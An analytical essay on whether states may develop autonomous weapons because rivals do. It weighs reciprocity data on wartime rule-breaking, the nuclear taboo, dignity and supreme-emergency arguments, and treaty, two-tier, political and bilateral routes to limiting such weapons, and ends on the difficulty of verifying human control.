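Morrow concludes that reciprocity enforces the laws of war, meaning that each side holds back partly because it expects the other to retaliate. After one side's first violation, the other had an almost five in six chance of committing one within five days. He looked for states that behaved well while their enemy committed frequent major violations and found few. In most of these cases, the better-behaved side had little ability to retaliate. Only seven, all involving the treatment of wounded soldiers, looked like a deliberate decision to keep to the rules anyway.

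This is strong evidence that even scrupulous states generally stop holding back when the enemy does. Democracies that had ratified the relevant treaty behaved somewhat better than other states, but democracies that hadn't ratified it had the worst record of all, which counts against the idea that democracies have stronger scruples. Part of the reason is that democracies bombed from the air on a large scale, and no treaty on aerial bombing was in force. Leaving out aerial bombing reduces the increase in violations by these democracies by about a third. For dictatorships, ratification made little difference by itself.

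A narrower form of the claim about moral disadvantage has some support. Reciprocity was weakest and overall conduct worst when only one side had ratified the treaty, and the results looked worse still when that side was a democracy. If European democracies joined a treaty on autonomous weapons and Russia didn't, they might hold back somewhat longer than Russia would. But Morrow had few cases of this kind, and most of the differences involving democracies could be due to chance.

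Morrow's results on timing fit the submarine order well. The risk that a state would break a rule was highest on the first day of a war and fell by more than half within a month. He explains that a state that sees an advantage in breaking a rule has a strong reason to do so early. This contradicts the common view that the first violations come from losing states desperate to avoid defeat. A government that plans to drop human approval in an emergency may therefore do so at the start of a war.

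The data describe conduct during wars, so they can't show whether moral objections kept a state from building a weapon. When both sides complied, the data also can't distinguish fear of retaliation from moral scruples. Chemical and biological weapons have the best compliance record of any subject, but the researchers counted a state as fully compliant if they found no reports that it had used them. They included states that had no such weapons, assuming that these states could have made some. In many cases of apparent restraint, the state may therefore have had no temptation to use these weapons.

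### How the nuclear taboo formed

Moral norms may matter more before a war than during one. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has studied why no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) describes the nuclear taboo as a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. American leaders in the 1950s expected the opposite, and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the use of nuclear weapons "would become accepted throughout the world". Forecasts that armies will inevitably adopt autonomous weapons could be wrong in the same way.

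The taboo also developed partly against the wishes of the United States, which for years opposed any ban on using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald gives much of the credit to protest movements, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons. This is encouraging for states that now want limits on autonomous weapons, because it suggests that the countries that have a weapon don't fully control what people think of it.

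Deterrence is still an obvious alternative explanation, since using a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power could be suicidal. Tannenwald replies that states also refrained when they had no retaliation to fear. Britain, for example, didn't use nuclear weapons against Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982. But it won that war without them, and using them would have outraged its allies.

The public's aversion may also be weaker than the word "taboo" implies. In the survey experiment *Atomic Aversion*, Americans' willingness to use nuclear weapons depended largely on how militarily useful the weapons would be. Similarly, in the experiments on autonomous drones, a small advantage in accuracy won over most respondents.

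### Which precedents fit autonomous weapons?

Autonomous weapons have a few things in common with the cases where restraint held. As with gas, many people find them more repellent than rifles, and rivals can retaliate with the same weapon. As with blinding lasers, which the CCW agreed to ban, the campaign for a ban began before most armies had the weapons. But governments may not have much time left to agree on another such ban, since Russia and Ukraine already seem to be testing drones that choose their own targets.

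The comparison with blinding lasers also depends on what a new treaty would forbid. China's proposed ban on weapons that nobody can stop once activated would require armies to give up about as little as the laser ban did, and would probably last just as well. A ban on attacking moving targets behind the front without human approval would require them to give up much more, and states at war would be much more tempted to break it.

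Landmines resemble autonomous weapons more closely in some ways. They are cheap, many countries can make them, and they appeal most to states that fear invasion. A mine is also a crude machine that kills without a human decision at the moment of the attack. Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states will probably see autonomous drones much as they now see mines, and they would find it hard to keep a treaty that Russia rejects.

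The submarine rule is probably the best comparison for a rule requiring human approval of drone attacks. It restricted how navies used a weapon they already owned, rather than banning it, and required a step that protected civilians but put the submarine in danger. Requiring human approval would hinder most drone attacks very little, but could make the drones useless when the enemy jams the link. The United States could drop the submarine rule with one message because the submarines were already at sea.

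A ban on autonomous weapons would be even harder to maintain than the mine treaty suggests, because autonomy is partly a matter of software. Poland must build up an industry before it can lay mines again, whereas an army whose drones already recognise targets might need only a software update to let them attack without human approval. Destroying stockpiles made the mine treaty more credible, but it would achieve little here, since the same drone would be legal or illegal under a ban depending on its program.

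Software also makes violations harder to detect. Gas injures its victims in recognisable ways, and survivors of a sunken ship can say whether it received a warning. An autonomous drone causes the same injuries as a piloted one. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the program only because the Russians hadn't encrypted it. Autonomous weapons are also hard to identify before an attack, as are biological weapons, whose laboratories can pass for medical ones. Reciprocity depends on knowing what the enemy did, so it would probably enforce a rule on autonomy less well than it enforced the ban on gas.

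Autonomy is also a matter of degree. Tannenwald calls the nuclear taboo a "bright line", since everyone would know if a state had crossed it, and says that people had to create that line and defend it against smaller and less destructive bombs. "No gas" is a similarly simple rule, but human control can weaken gradually. An officer who once spent ten minutes on a target might now spend twenty seconds, or an operator who used to choose a truck might now choose a stretch of road. The German army needed a legal argument about cylinders to get around the promise of 1899, and a government would have far more room to argue its way around a rule on human control.

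Morrow found that states obeyed the rules best where only commanders could break them, as with gas, and worst where any soldier could, as with the treatment of prisoners and civilians. When soldiers break the rules, the enemy can't easily tell whether their government ordered it, and retaliation can spread by mistake. Autonomous weapons could fit either pattern. If headquarters controls the software, using it without human approval is the state's decision. But if front-line units can install cheap guidance modules and change the settings themselves, some may let the weapons attack without human approval, whatever their government has promised.

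## Does a rival's lack of restraint release a state from its own?

Morrow's data show that states usually break the laws of war once their enemies do, but not whether doing so is justified. A rival's conduct can outweigh a state's moral reasons for restraint, but it rarely cancels them, and it justifies developing a weapon much more easily than using one.

### The argument from rivals

Officials who cite rivals seldom state the whole argument, which goes roughly like this:

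1. Rivals will build weapons that choose and kill people without human approval.
2. If a state holds back, those rivals will win.
3. Their victory would be worse than the wrong of building the weapons.
4. A state may do something wrong if nothing else will prevent something worse.

It follows that the state may build the weapons. A stronger version replaces "may" with "must" in the fourth step and in the conclusion.

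Russia's drones give the first step some support. The second looks weak for most missions, because requiring human approval usually gives up little military advantage, and a state can often respond with other weapons. The third depends on the war, since losing to an invader who murders civilians is far worse than losing a dispute over a reef. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), says that even people who object to autonomous weapons must consider whether holding back alone is ethical if adversaries gain "decisive" advantages, a condition that a small advantage would not meet.

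The fourth step is purely ethical, and whether it holds depends on what is wrong with the weapons. According to *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes objections that depend on the technology's limits from objections that apply however much the technology improves.

### If the objection is to the consequences

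If autonomous weapons are wrong because they do more harm than good, a rival's conduct can change whether it is wrong to use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over a whole war such a weapon would mistakenly kill 200 more civilians than a supervised one, and that defeat would lead to an occupation that kills 50,000 people. If the weapon lowers the chance of defeat by a tenth of a percentage point, it prevents 50 deaths on average, and someone who counts only deaths should reject it. If it lowers the chance by a full point, it prevents 500, and the same person should want it. A rival that fields such weapons could move a state from the first case to the second.

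But the rival's weapons don't change the figure of 200. A Russian drone that picks its own targets doesn't make a similar Ukrainian drone any better at telling an army truck from an ambulance.

Another objection about consequences is that democracies will go to war more readily if machines die in place of their soldiers. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, and thinks its supporters understate it. Voters also dislike killing foreign civilians, so more accurate weapons would remove a second reason to avoid war. If each war killed 20% fewer civilians but there were 30% more wars, total civilian deaths would rise by 4%. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, law professors whom Heller cites, reply that giving up protective weapons for this reason turns soldiers and civilians into hostages for their leaders' good behaviour. The objection also barely applies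 to a country that a rival has already invaded, because that country didn't choose the war.

### If the wrong is done to the victim

The philosopher Robert Sparrow bases his version of the dignity objection on Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war an attacker must treat the enemy as a person. When a machine picks the victim, nobody decides whether that particular person should die. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues more briefly that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them.

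If this objection is right, it remains right when the enemy builds the same weapons. The victim may be a conscript who had no say in what his government built, and he doesn't lose his dignity because of its decision. Similarly, an enemy's torture of prisoners doesn't make it acceptable to torture captured enemy soldiers.

A rival's conduct could still outweigh the moral objection to autonomous weapons, and several critics of the weapons accept that their objection could be outweighed. Heller quotes Sparrow as saying that there would be a strong case for autonomous weapons if they killed fewer noncombatants than human troops. He also quotes three other philosophers who think that reducing civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might override their own moral objection. Preventing a terrible defeat could presumably do the same. Daniele Amoroso and his co-authors disagree, because they hold that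 no technical improvement could override human dignity. Anyone who extends that view to military defeat would reject the fourth step of the argument from rivals.

A state whose duty no longer applies could build whatever it liked, but a state whose duty is only outweighed by something else should still do as little wrong as it can. It could let its machines attack vehicles but not people on foot, require human approval wherever the radio link works, and give up the weapons when the danger passes.

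Sparrow's own argument depends somewhat more on rivals' conduct than this suggests. He admits that a robot may be just a tool of the officer who launches it, in which case the officer has the same relationship to the victim as someone who fires a cruise missile. He then relies on convention, arguing that the objection has moral force because most people think that sending a robot to kill shows contempt for the victim, much as mutilating a corpse does. But conventions change, and if a dozen armies used these weapons for twenty years, people might stop seeing contempt in their use. This version of the objection would then lose most of its force. One rival's use of them today doesn't change the convention.

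Heller denies that autonomous weapons involve any special wrong to outweigh. He argues that the machine doesn't decide anything, because people chose the kinds of targets it attacks. Militaries have also long used weapons and tactics that don't involve choosing a particular victim. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range, and barrage fire fills an area with shells. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, likewise calls the moral distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

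These examples seem to refute the idea that every killing in war requires a decision about that particular victim. They are a weaker answer to the objection to software that sorts people into those to kill and those to spare, because a barrage doesn't sort anyone. Heller's closer example is "signature strikes", in which American drone crews attacked groups of men whose names they didn't know but who fitted a pattern of terrorist activity. But many people object to those strikes too, so the comparison may be a reason to reject the strikes rather than accept the machines. Heller concedes that nobody can disprove the dignity objection, which he calls an article of faith.

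### If nobody is responsible

A rival's conduct doesn't fill a gap in responsibility. If a machine kills a family by mistake and nobody is answerable, the relatives still have no one to hold to account, even if the enemy has similar machines.

The state may be able to fill the gap itself, though. Simpson and Müller compare killer robots with other engineered products, for which regulators set how often a product may fail. They argue that some fatal malfunctions could be permissible, and assign responsibility for regulation as well as for faults. Heller adds that a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a war crime even if the court can't identify which subordinate committed it, as long as the culprit belonged to a group under the commander's control. He expects real gaps to be very rare. If he is right, the objection requires a state to sort out its rules before it uses the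 weapons, whatever its rivals do.

### Protecting one's own soldiers

States also have duties to the soldiers they send into battle. In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser proposed the principle of unnecessary risk. Under this principle, a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to lethal risks it could avoid without a significant loss of military capability. He used the principle to defend remotely piloted drones, and it applies whatever weapons the enemy has. But he refused to extend it to autonomous weapons because he thought the objections to them outweighed it.

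Erich Riesen, another philosopher, thinks Strawser should have extended his argument. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, Riesen adds psychological harm and guilt to the risks that a state should spare its soldiers. Autonomous weapons would spread the blame for mistakes among designers, testers, regulators and commanders. Riesen thinks this is better than leaving one young soldier to bear all of it, just as it is better for a hundred people to feel a slight pain than for one to be in agony. To the worry that shared blame makes people careless, he replies that sharing blame can't change how a machine behaves. But it can change how carefully a company tests the machine, or how readily a general launches it.

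It isn't clear how much suffering this would prevent. Heller cites studies in which drone operators had far lower rates of post-traumatic stress than soldiers in close combat, while Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* calls the reported rates among operators extremely high.

The gain in physical safety also varies. A pilot in Nevada is already about as safe as anyone in a war can be, but the pilots of small drones in Ukraine work near the front, where Russian forces hunt them. A rival can therefore strengthen this argument by making piloting more dangerous. Heller applies Strawser's principle to Ukraine for a similar reason, and doubts that a country fighting for its survival should have to risk soldiers when machines could replace them. However, the principle helps only the side whose war is just, and armies already ask soldiers to accept some danger to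 spare civilians.

### Supreme emergency

The best-known argument for breaking the rules of war in desperate circumstances is Michael Walzer's, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argues that a state may set aside the usual limits in a "supreme emergency". *Even Dirtier Hands in War* summarises his conditions: the state is the victim of aggression, is about to lose the war, and would suffer a catastrophe, such as widespread atrocities, if it lost. Walzer's example is Britain's bombing of German cities when it stood almost alone against the Nazis. He thought the excuse no longer held later in the war, when Britain had powerful allies.

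Walzer's exception makes civilians permissible targets, as Nathanson (2012) points out in *The supreme emergency exception*. Using an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers is surely less wrong than deliberately bombing civilians, so anyone who accepts the exception should accept such weapons in the same circumstances.

Those circumstances are rare, and a rival's mere possession of autonomous weapons doesn't create a supreme emergency. The United States isn't about to lose a war for its survival, so it can't use this argument to justify its current programmes. Ukraine plausibly met all the conditions in early 2022, when Russian troops were approaching Kyiv. It is less clear that it met them in 2026, when it was apparently testing fully autonomous drones in Crimea. It was still in grave danger then, but not obviously close to defeat.

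Philosophers also disagree about whether the exception is sound. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, finds at least four major problems with it. The first is that it contradicts Walzer's own view that people have rights that calculations of benefit can't override. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends it as tightly limited and consistent with the rest of Walzer's thought. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, notes that some just war theorists consider the protection of civilians absolute.

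In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Waldron considers whether our enemies could use the exception too. That possibility is a serious problem for the argument from rivals in general. Russia claims to be defending itself against NATO, and if a state's own belief that it faces catastrophe were enough, Russia could justify its drones the same way. The exception therefore has to depend on who actually attacked whom. Governments at war rarely agree on that, so in practice both sides will probably claim the exception.

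### Developing, possessing and using

An emergency may last only weeks, but a new weapon can take years to develop, so a state that waits until it is losing to start developing one will be too late. This is probably the best reason for developing autonomous weapons in peacetime, though it doesn't justify using them before an emergency.

The dignity objection applies most directly to use, since a prototype on a test range doesn't choose anyone to kill. A state can also learn from research how such weapons fail and how to defend against them. The case for research is therefore fairly strong even for a government that never intends to use the weapons, provided it can keep to that intention.

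Possessing autonomous weapons is harder to judge than using them. A stock of them might deter a rival from using its own, but a state that thinks such use is wrong would then be threatening to do it anyway. Nuclear deterrence raises the same problem. It is less clear that the threat would work with autonomous weapons, because a government may accept the risk of losing some trucks to drones but would not accept losing a city to a nuclear strike.

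Each step also makes the next one easier. When removing human approval takes only a software change, a promise to develop the weapon but not use it depends almost entirely on the government's self-control. If development sets off a race, the state will also have helped create the threat it cites as justification.

International law also imposes duties before a weapon is used. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a weapon would be lawful when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but conducts such reviews, according to Dakota Digital Academy.

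### Reciprocity and reprisals in law

In an ordinary treaty, one side's serious breach may allow the other to suspend its own obligations. The laws of war mostly don't work this way. The ICRC explains that reciprocity can help determine whether a treaty applies between two states, but that a state's duty to respect the treaty does not depend on whether the other side does.

These duties still bind a state after a rival's breach because they protect people who usually had no part in it. If one army shoots prisoners, revenge would fall on its own captured soldiers, most of whom had no part in the shootings. In the Kupreškić case, over a 1993 massacre of Bosnian Muslims in the village of Ahmići, the defendants pointed to similar crimes by the other side. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected this defence in 2000.

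Some rules do depend on reciprocity. *Does One Illegality Merit Another?* explains that many states made reservations to the Geneva gas protocol that let them respond in kind to a gas attack without any further legal excuse.

The law also narrowly permits belligerent reprisals, which are normally illegal acts that a state commits to make its enemy obey the law again. Customary rules set conditions on a reprisal's purpose, proportionality and circumstances, according to Rymarczyk (2025). The state must be responding to a serious violation, must have tried other means first and must stop once the enemy complies. The ICRC lists many targets as always off limits, including prisoners, the wounded, civilians and their property. *Reappraising Reprisals Against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2024) notes some doubt about whether the ban on reprisals against civilians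 binds every state, because a few states have stayed out of the First Additional Protocol or qualified their acceptance of it. It also says that reprisals tend to hurt people who weren't responsible and to provoke further violations.

Reprisals currently have little bearing on autonomous weapons. No treaty specifically bans such weapons, so a state that builds them and uses them lawfully doesn't need to justify itself by pointing to a rival's conduct. A rival that only develops them hasn't broken any rule that a reprisal could enforce. If a weapon can't tell soldiers from civilians, using it in a populated area is illegal even if the enemy does the same. A reprisal has to end when the violation does, so it couldn't justify a permanent programme.

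### Could restraint itself be wrong?

The argument from rivals rests on the premise that autonomous weapons are an evil that may be necessary. If Ronald Arkin is right that they would spare civilians, a state should develop them even if no rival does, because more civilians would die if it held back. Heller thinks the law would then require their use, because the First Additional Protocol obliges armies to take constant care to spare civilians.

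Arkin's design includes software that blocks an attack unless the attack satisfies every programmed legal rule. Commanders would load the coordinates of hospitals and schools, and in doubtful cases the software would not fire. The article from Dakota Digital Academy applies this to the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. A machine with this software wouldn't have fired by itself, and would have warned any human who tried to override it. Riesen adds that a robot can wait or use non-lethal force, because nobody on its own side dies if it waits too long.

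The best reply to this case is that most of these benefits don't require removing the human. In the Kunduz example, the hospital is safer because software can stop an attack, and it could do so just as well if a person also had to approve each attack. Requiring both to agree would probably prevent more mistakes than relying on either alone, if the person really checks. A state can therefore refrain from autonomous killing and still adopt nearly all the humane features of Arkin's design.

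This reply doesn't cover cases where the radio link fails and an autonomous weapon could still make a precise attack that a supervised one could not. Not attacking is usually safer for the civilians nearby, but a commander who can't use the drone might shell the whole area with artillery instead. Requiring human approval would have a moral drawback of its own if reliable tests showed that commanders often resorted to artillery in this way and that the machines were more accurate, but nobody has published such tests.

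Arkin's case and the argument from rivals also support different machines. Arkin's would hold its fire whenever it was unsure, while a general worried about losing to a faster enemy wants one that fires quickly. The Dakota Digital Academy article acknowledges that another army could make firing the default. A government that uses both arguments to justify the same weapon should explain which kind it is building.

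### Does "moral asymmetry" flatter the speaker?

A government that says its rivals have fewer scruples looks more principled and gains an excuse to abandon its own restraint. Critics are right to be suspicious when that government also refuses binding rules, as the United States does. In December 2021 the American delegate in Geneva, Josh Dorosin, ruled out a ban and suggested a non-binding code of conduct. Heller counts the United States and Britain among seventy states that backed human control in a joint statement the following year, but those states also noted in it that states disagreed about what human control requires.

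A government can refuse a treaty and still have sincere scruples, but the refusal weakens its argument that rivals leave it no choice, because the treaty might have restrained those rivals. International law has a similar rule, under which a state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation that made the act necessary. How much this counts against the United States is debatable, since Russia would probably have blocked a treaty anyway.

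General Moore's boast about a Judeo-Christian society also adds nothing to the case for building the weapons, even if it is true, because that case depends on what rivals will build and how terrible their victory would be. A Russian victory in Ukraine would be terrible because of what Russia does to the people it conquers, whatever its officers think of autonomous weapons. A rival that had no scruples about them but no wish to attack anyone would give a state little reason to arm.

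Governments that support a treaty can also think too well of themselves, especially if they couldn't build the weapons anyway. Any government that claims a higher standard could make the claim more credible by naming something it wouldn't do even if its rivals did. The United States has not clearly done so for autonomous weapons, since its directive lets senior officials approve a weapon that selects human targets.

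## What could limit these weapons when states do not share a moral view?

Two governments can accept the same limit on a weapon for different reasons. One may oppose letting machines target people because it thinks this violates human dignity, and the other because it fears the machines would be used against its own troops. An agreement on autonomous weapons will probably have to work this way. There are four main routes to an agreement, and they can overlap. For example, a treaty made outside the CCW could contain the two-tier rules.

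| Route | Whom it binds | What it requires | How others might notice cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty outside the CCW | Only the states that join | Whatever the members agree on | Inspections if members accept them, otherwise wreckage and leaks |
| Two-tier rules | States that accept them, inside or outside the CCW | No weapons that can't obey the laws of war, and limits on the rest | Partly from what the weapons hit and where |
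| Political commitments | Nobody, legally | Testing, legal reviews, training and record-keeping | Hardly at all, because the promises are vague |
| Agreements on shared interests | Usually two or a few rivals | A narrow promise, such as human control of nuclear weapons | Spying, or an unanswered call in a crisis |

### A treaty among willing states

In November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties gave themselves two more years, and any one of them can still block a binding protocol. Some observers and former officers therefore think states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW, according to the Greek site Infocom. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. The UN General Assembly could start negotiations by a two-thirds majority, as it did for the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear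 weapons. Or a few governments could run their own conference, as Canada did for landmines and Norway and Ireland did for cluster munitions.

Enough states seem to support negotiations to win a vote in the General Assembly. The Red Cross counts 163 states that backed the Assembly committee's call in October 2026 to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That is well over two-thirds of the UN's members, though some of them might not vote for talks that the major military powers would boycott. Russia told the CCW in September that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, according to the United Nations transcript. Drafting need not take long either, since the seven states that proposed a CCW protocol asked for only 25 days of negotiations in 2027, as Løvold reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to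 launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026).

Stop Killer Robots points to a third route, through Article 8 of the CCW. If a majority of the parties (65 or more) agree to a written proposal, the UN must call a negotiating conference open to every state. By Human Rights Watch's count, 70 parties already favoured negotiations in September. But under Article 8 such a conference adopts protocols the same way states adopted the convention in 1980, by consensus, so Russia could attend and claim a veto there too.

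A treaty could make autonomous weapons more shameful to own, even for states that don't join. Bode and colleagues argue that the nuclear ban puts this kind of moral and political pressure on the nuclear powers, even though they are unlikely to sign it. Critics they cite reply that the ban puts no pressure on states convinced that nuclear weapons are useful. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also refuse to sell parts to outsiders or to allow the weapons in joint operations, but neither refusal would hurt outsiders much. The computers in Russia's drones are American and widely available, and when European states banned cluster munitions, they wrote in an exception that lets them fight alongside allies who still use them.

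Critics usually object that such a treaty would bind only states that already restrain themselves, and in the short run they are largely right. A state in the middle range of the game described earlier holds back only if it trusts its rival to do the same, and a treaty that Russia ignores gives Estonia no reason to trust Russia. The treaty could even leave Estonia worse off, because Russia could conclude that Estonia will hold back whatever Russia does.

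Members could reduce that problem by reserving the right to respond in kind, as many states did when they joined the Geneva gas protocol. Such a right might have kept some countries from leaving the landmine treaty. It would also turn the ban into a promise not to use the weapons first, which is much less than campaigners want.

The objection is weaker over a longer period, because more states are becoming able to build these weapons. A treaty might keep a country with no pressing enemy from starting to build them, and reassure its neighbours. It would also put a standard of human control in writing. Bode and colleagues argue that armies are now setting a lower standard through the weapons they design and use. These benefits seem real but modest, and none would help a country that faces Russia now.

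### What two-tier rules would require of a weapon

The CCW expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is a detailed public version of the two-tier proposal. States weakened it before adopting a text in September 2026, so it shows what such rules could look like, not what governments have accepted. The basic structure seems to have survived. The president of the November conference said the next two years of work would clarify which weapons the laws of war allow states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

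The draft's first tier prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are indiscriminate by nature or otherwise can't be used in compliance with the laws of war. It also prohibits any use whose effects the attacker can't anticipate and limit. An army would therefore have to know how its drone behaves in the place where it plans to use it. If engineers had tested the drone only over open fields, its commander would have little basis for predicting what it would do in a city.

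The second tier permits the remaining weapons within limits. Whether a weapon meets the definition depends on what it can do. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, said on 4 September that the weapon's main function and its designers' purpose do not matter, according to a United Nations transcript. Like the Pentagon's directive, the definition excludes a drone that attacks only a formation its operators have picked, but it covers one that looks for tanks in general.

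A rule on target types would require a fixed list of things the software may attack. The draft would restrict the weapons to military objects. Programmers describe a target to the software by features such as its weight, sound or radar signature. Bode and colleagues note that these descriptions typically cover unintended targets too, because a broad description misses fewer of the intended ones. A strict rule would force armies to use narrower descriptions, and their weapons would then fail to recognize more enemy tanks.

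The ICRC (2026) wants a tighter rule, which would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature. A tank always qualifies, but a petrol station or a civilian lorry becomes a military target only because of how it is used, which usually can't be identified on camera. The Russian drone that was apparently looking for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia would break this rule. Ukraine's Hornets could attack armoured vehicles under it, but not civilian lorries carrying shells.

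The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds calls this a moral line and says better technology can't fix the problem, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). A government that rejects her argument could still accept the ban for a practical reason, because soldiers who are surrendering can be hard to distinguish from those who are still fighting.

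To obey a limit on its search area, a drone would need to store the boundary and navigate well enough to stay inside it when the enemy jams satellite signals. If it lost track of its position, it would have to break off its mission. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is one civilian lorry for every two square kilometres and the software mistakes 2% of them for army trucks. A drone that searches everything within 5 km of a point covers about 79 square kilometres, containing about 39 lorries, and has a 55% chance of making at least one such mistake. If it searches only within 2.5 km, the area contains about 10 lorries and the chance falls to 18%.

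A time limit is easy to build, since it needs only a clock. It matters because a commander's information goes out of date, and a road that was empty at noon may be full of refugees at three. But a short limit would badly weaken a weapon like Harpy, which circles until an enemy radar comes on, because the crew could leave the radar off until Harpy reached its time limit.

The draft also mentions limiting the number of attacks. A drone that blows itself up attacks only once, so this limit would mainly affect robotic sentry guns, and also swarms if it covers the whole operation rather than each drone.

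Human supervision is the vaguest of the limits. The draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and says states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" means that a drone with no antenna to receive a deactivation command could comply by destroying itself after a failed search. Turkey said in September that the agreed text should not be read as requiring constant direct control.

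A strict rule would require a working link for the whole flight and an operator who can use it properly. Bode and colleagues, drawing on research into air defence crews, say this operator needs a working knowledge of how the system picks targets, a good picture of the situation and the ability to question what the system proposes. Such a rule would ban the Zaporizhzhia drone, as well as autonomous attacks wherever the enemy jams the link, which is where armies most want to use them.

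Most of these limits were phrased as things states "should" do, and none included a number. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that observers at a January meeting had other complaints. Legal reviews, testing and training were only recommendations. States could keep prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, an exception borrowed from the cluster munition treaty without that treaty's reporting duties. The draft also didn't require users to be retrained when an AI system was updated, even though these systems change constantly.

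Two-tier rules are still the best candidate for a binding agreement between states that disagree morally. A government can accept limits on area and time simply because it doesn't trust the software. But these rules would not restrict most current drone warfare. According to KPBS, the UN attributes 80% of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones, and people still control those drones.

### The 2023 declaration and the summits

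In February 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but not Russia or China. The endorsing states promised, among other things, to have lawyers review AI weapons, to put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, to test systems thoroughly and to be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't require a person to approve attacks. It resembles the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so it added little to what the Pentagon was already doing, but it may have given some allies their first rules on military AI.

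In the same month, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM, for "responsible AI in the military domain". Each summit produced a non-binding document.

| Summit | States that endorsed its document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

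The figures for the first two summits come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, says China endorsed neither summit's document. But it treats the two summits together, so RSIS's more specific account is probably right. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, 85 states attended and 35 signed on the day.

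The host, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine among the states supporting the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Several of them reportedly resisted binding rules later that year, so political commitments cover some arms producers that a treaty wouldn't. But they no longer cover the largest producers. The United States and China are missing from the list, as are Russia, Israel and India.

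REAIM (2026) covers more than autonomous weapons. It says decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, and that the right degree of human involvement depends partly on training and fatigue. That would apply to an officer who spends twenty seconds approving each name from Lavender. But the document sets no minimum time or standard for checking, and a government that ignored it would not break any law.

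Promises this easy to make, like speeches, can't show that a state has scruples. The promises may help as technical advice, since armies that test their weapons properly will make fewer mistakes. Even that benefit depends on governments staying interested, and RSIS reports that the 2026 summit ended with no indication of another.

### Agreements between rivals

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree without thinking well of each other's morals, because a nuclear war that a machine started by mistake would be a disaster for both countries, and it's hard to see what either would gain by letting AI decide. Each would want to keep this promise even if the other broke it, so it hardly needs verification.

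For the same reason, it probably didn't stop either country from doing anything it had planned. It also hasn't spread well. A year later, neither government supported a wider version of the principle at the UN, a General Assembly resolution on human control of nuclear command systems that covered more than the decision to launch. The United States, under a new president, voted against it. China either opposed it or abstained, as RSIS notes every nuclear-armed state did. The 2026 summit also left nuclear weapons out of its document, although its expert commission had recommended a binding agreement on them.

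In September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to discuss AI incidents, according to Axios. It isn't clear whether the channel covers weapons, but it could be useful if it does. If a faulty American drone attacked a Chinese patrol boat, China would see an unprovoked attack unless it quickly received an explanation. When only one side knows that an attack was a mistake, the misunderstanding can trap both states in conflict. Through the channel, Washington could at least tell China that it considers the attack an accident.

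China might not believe a caller who said an attack was unintended, since a government that attacked on purpose would say the same thing. But contact can build some credibility over time. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to avoid dangerous encounters at sea, without either side giving up any ships, and then met regularly to review the incidents that still happened.

Rival states also share an interest in keeping autonomous weapons away from terrorists and criminals. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, told KPBS that some of these weapons are easy to buy or even build, unlike nuclear weapons. Russia, China and the United States could therefore all want controls on the sale of targeting software. However, the parts have civilian uses, and governments that arm militias abroad would want exceptions for those militias.

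### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Limits that deprive a state of a real military advantage need some way to catch cheating. This is difficult, and the clearest example is a small attack drone with a camera, a radio and a computer trained to recognise trucks.

1. Under human control, the software marks a truck on the pilot's screen and waits. Once the pilot approves, it steers the drone into the truck.
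2. The waiting is a small part of the program. A programmer can remove it, or have the drone approve its own target whenever it loses the link.
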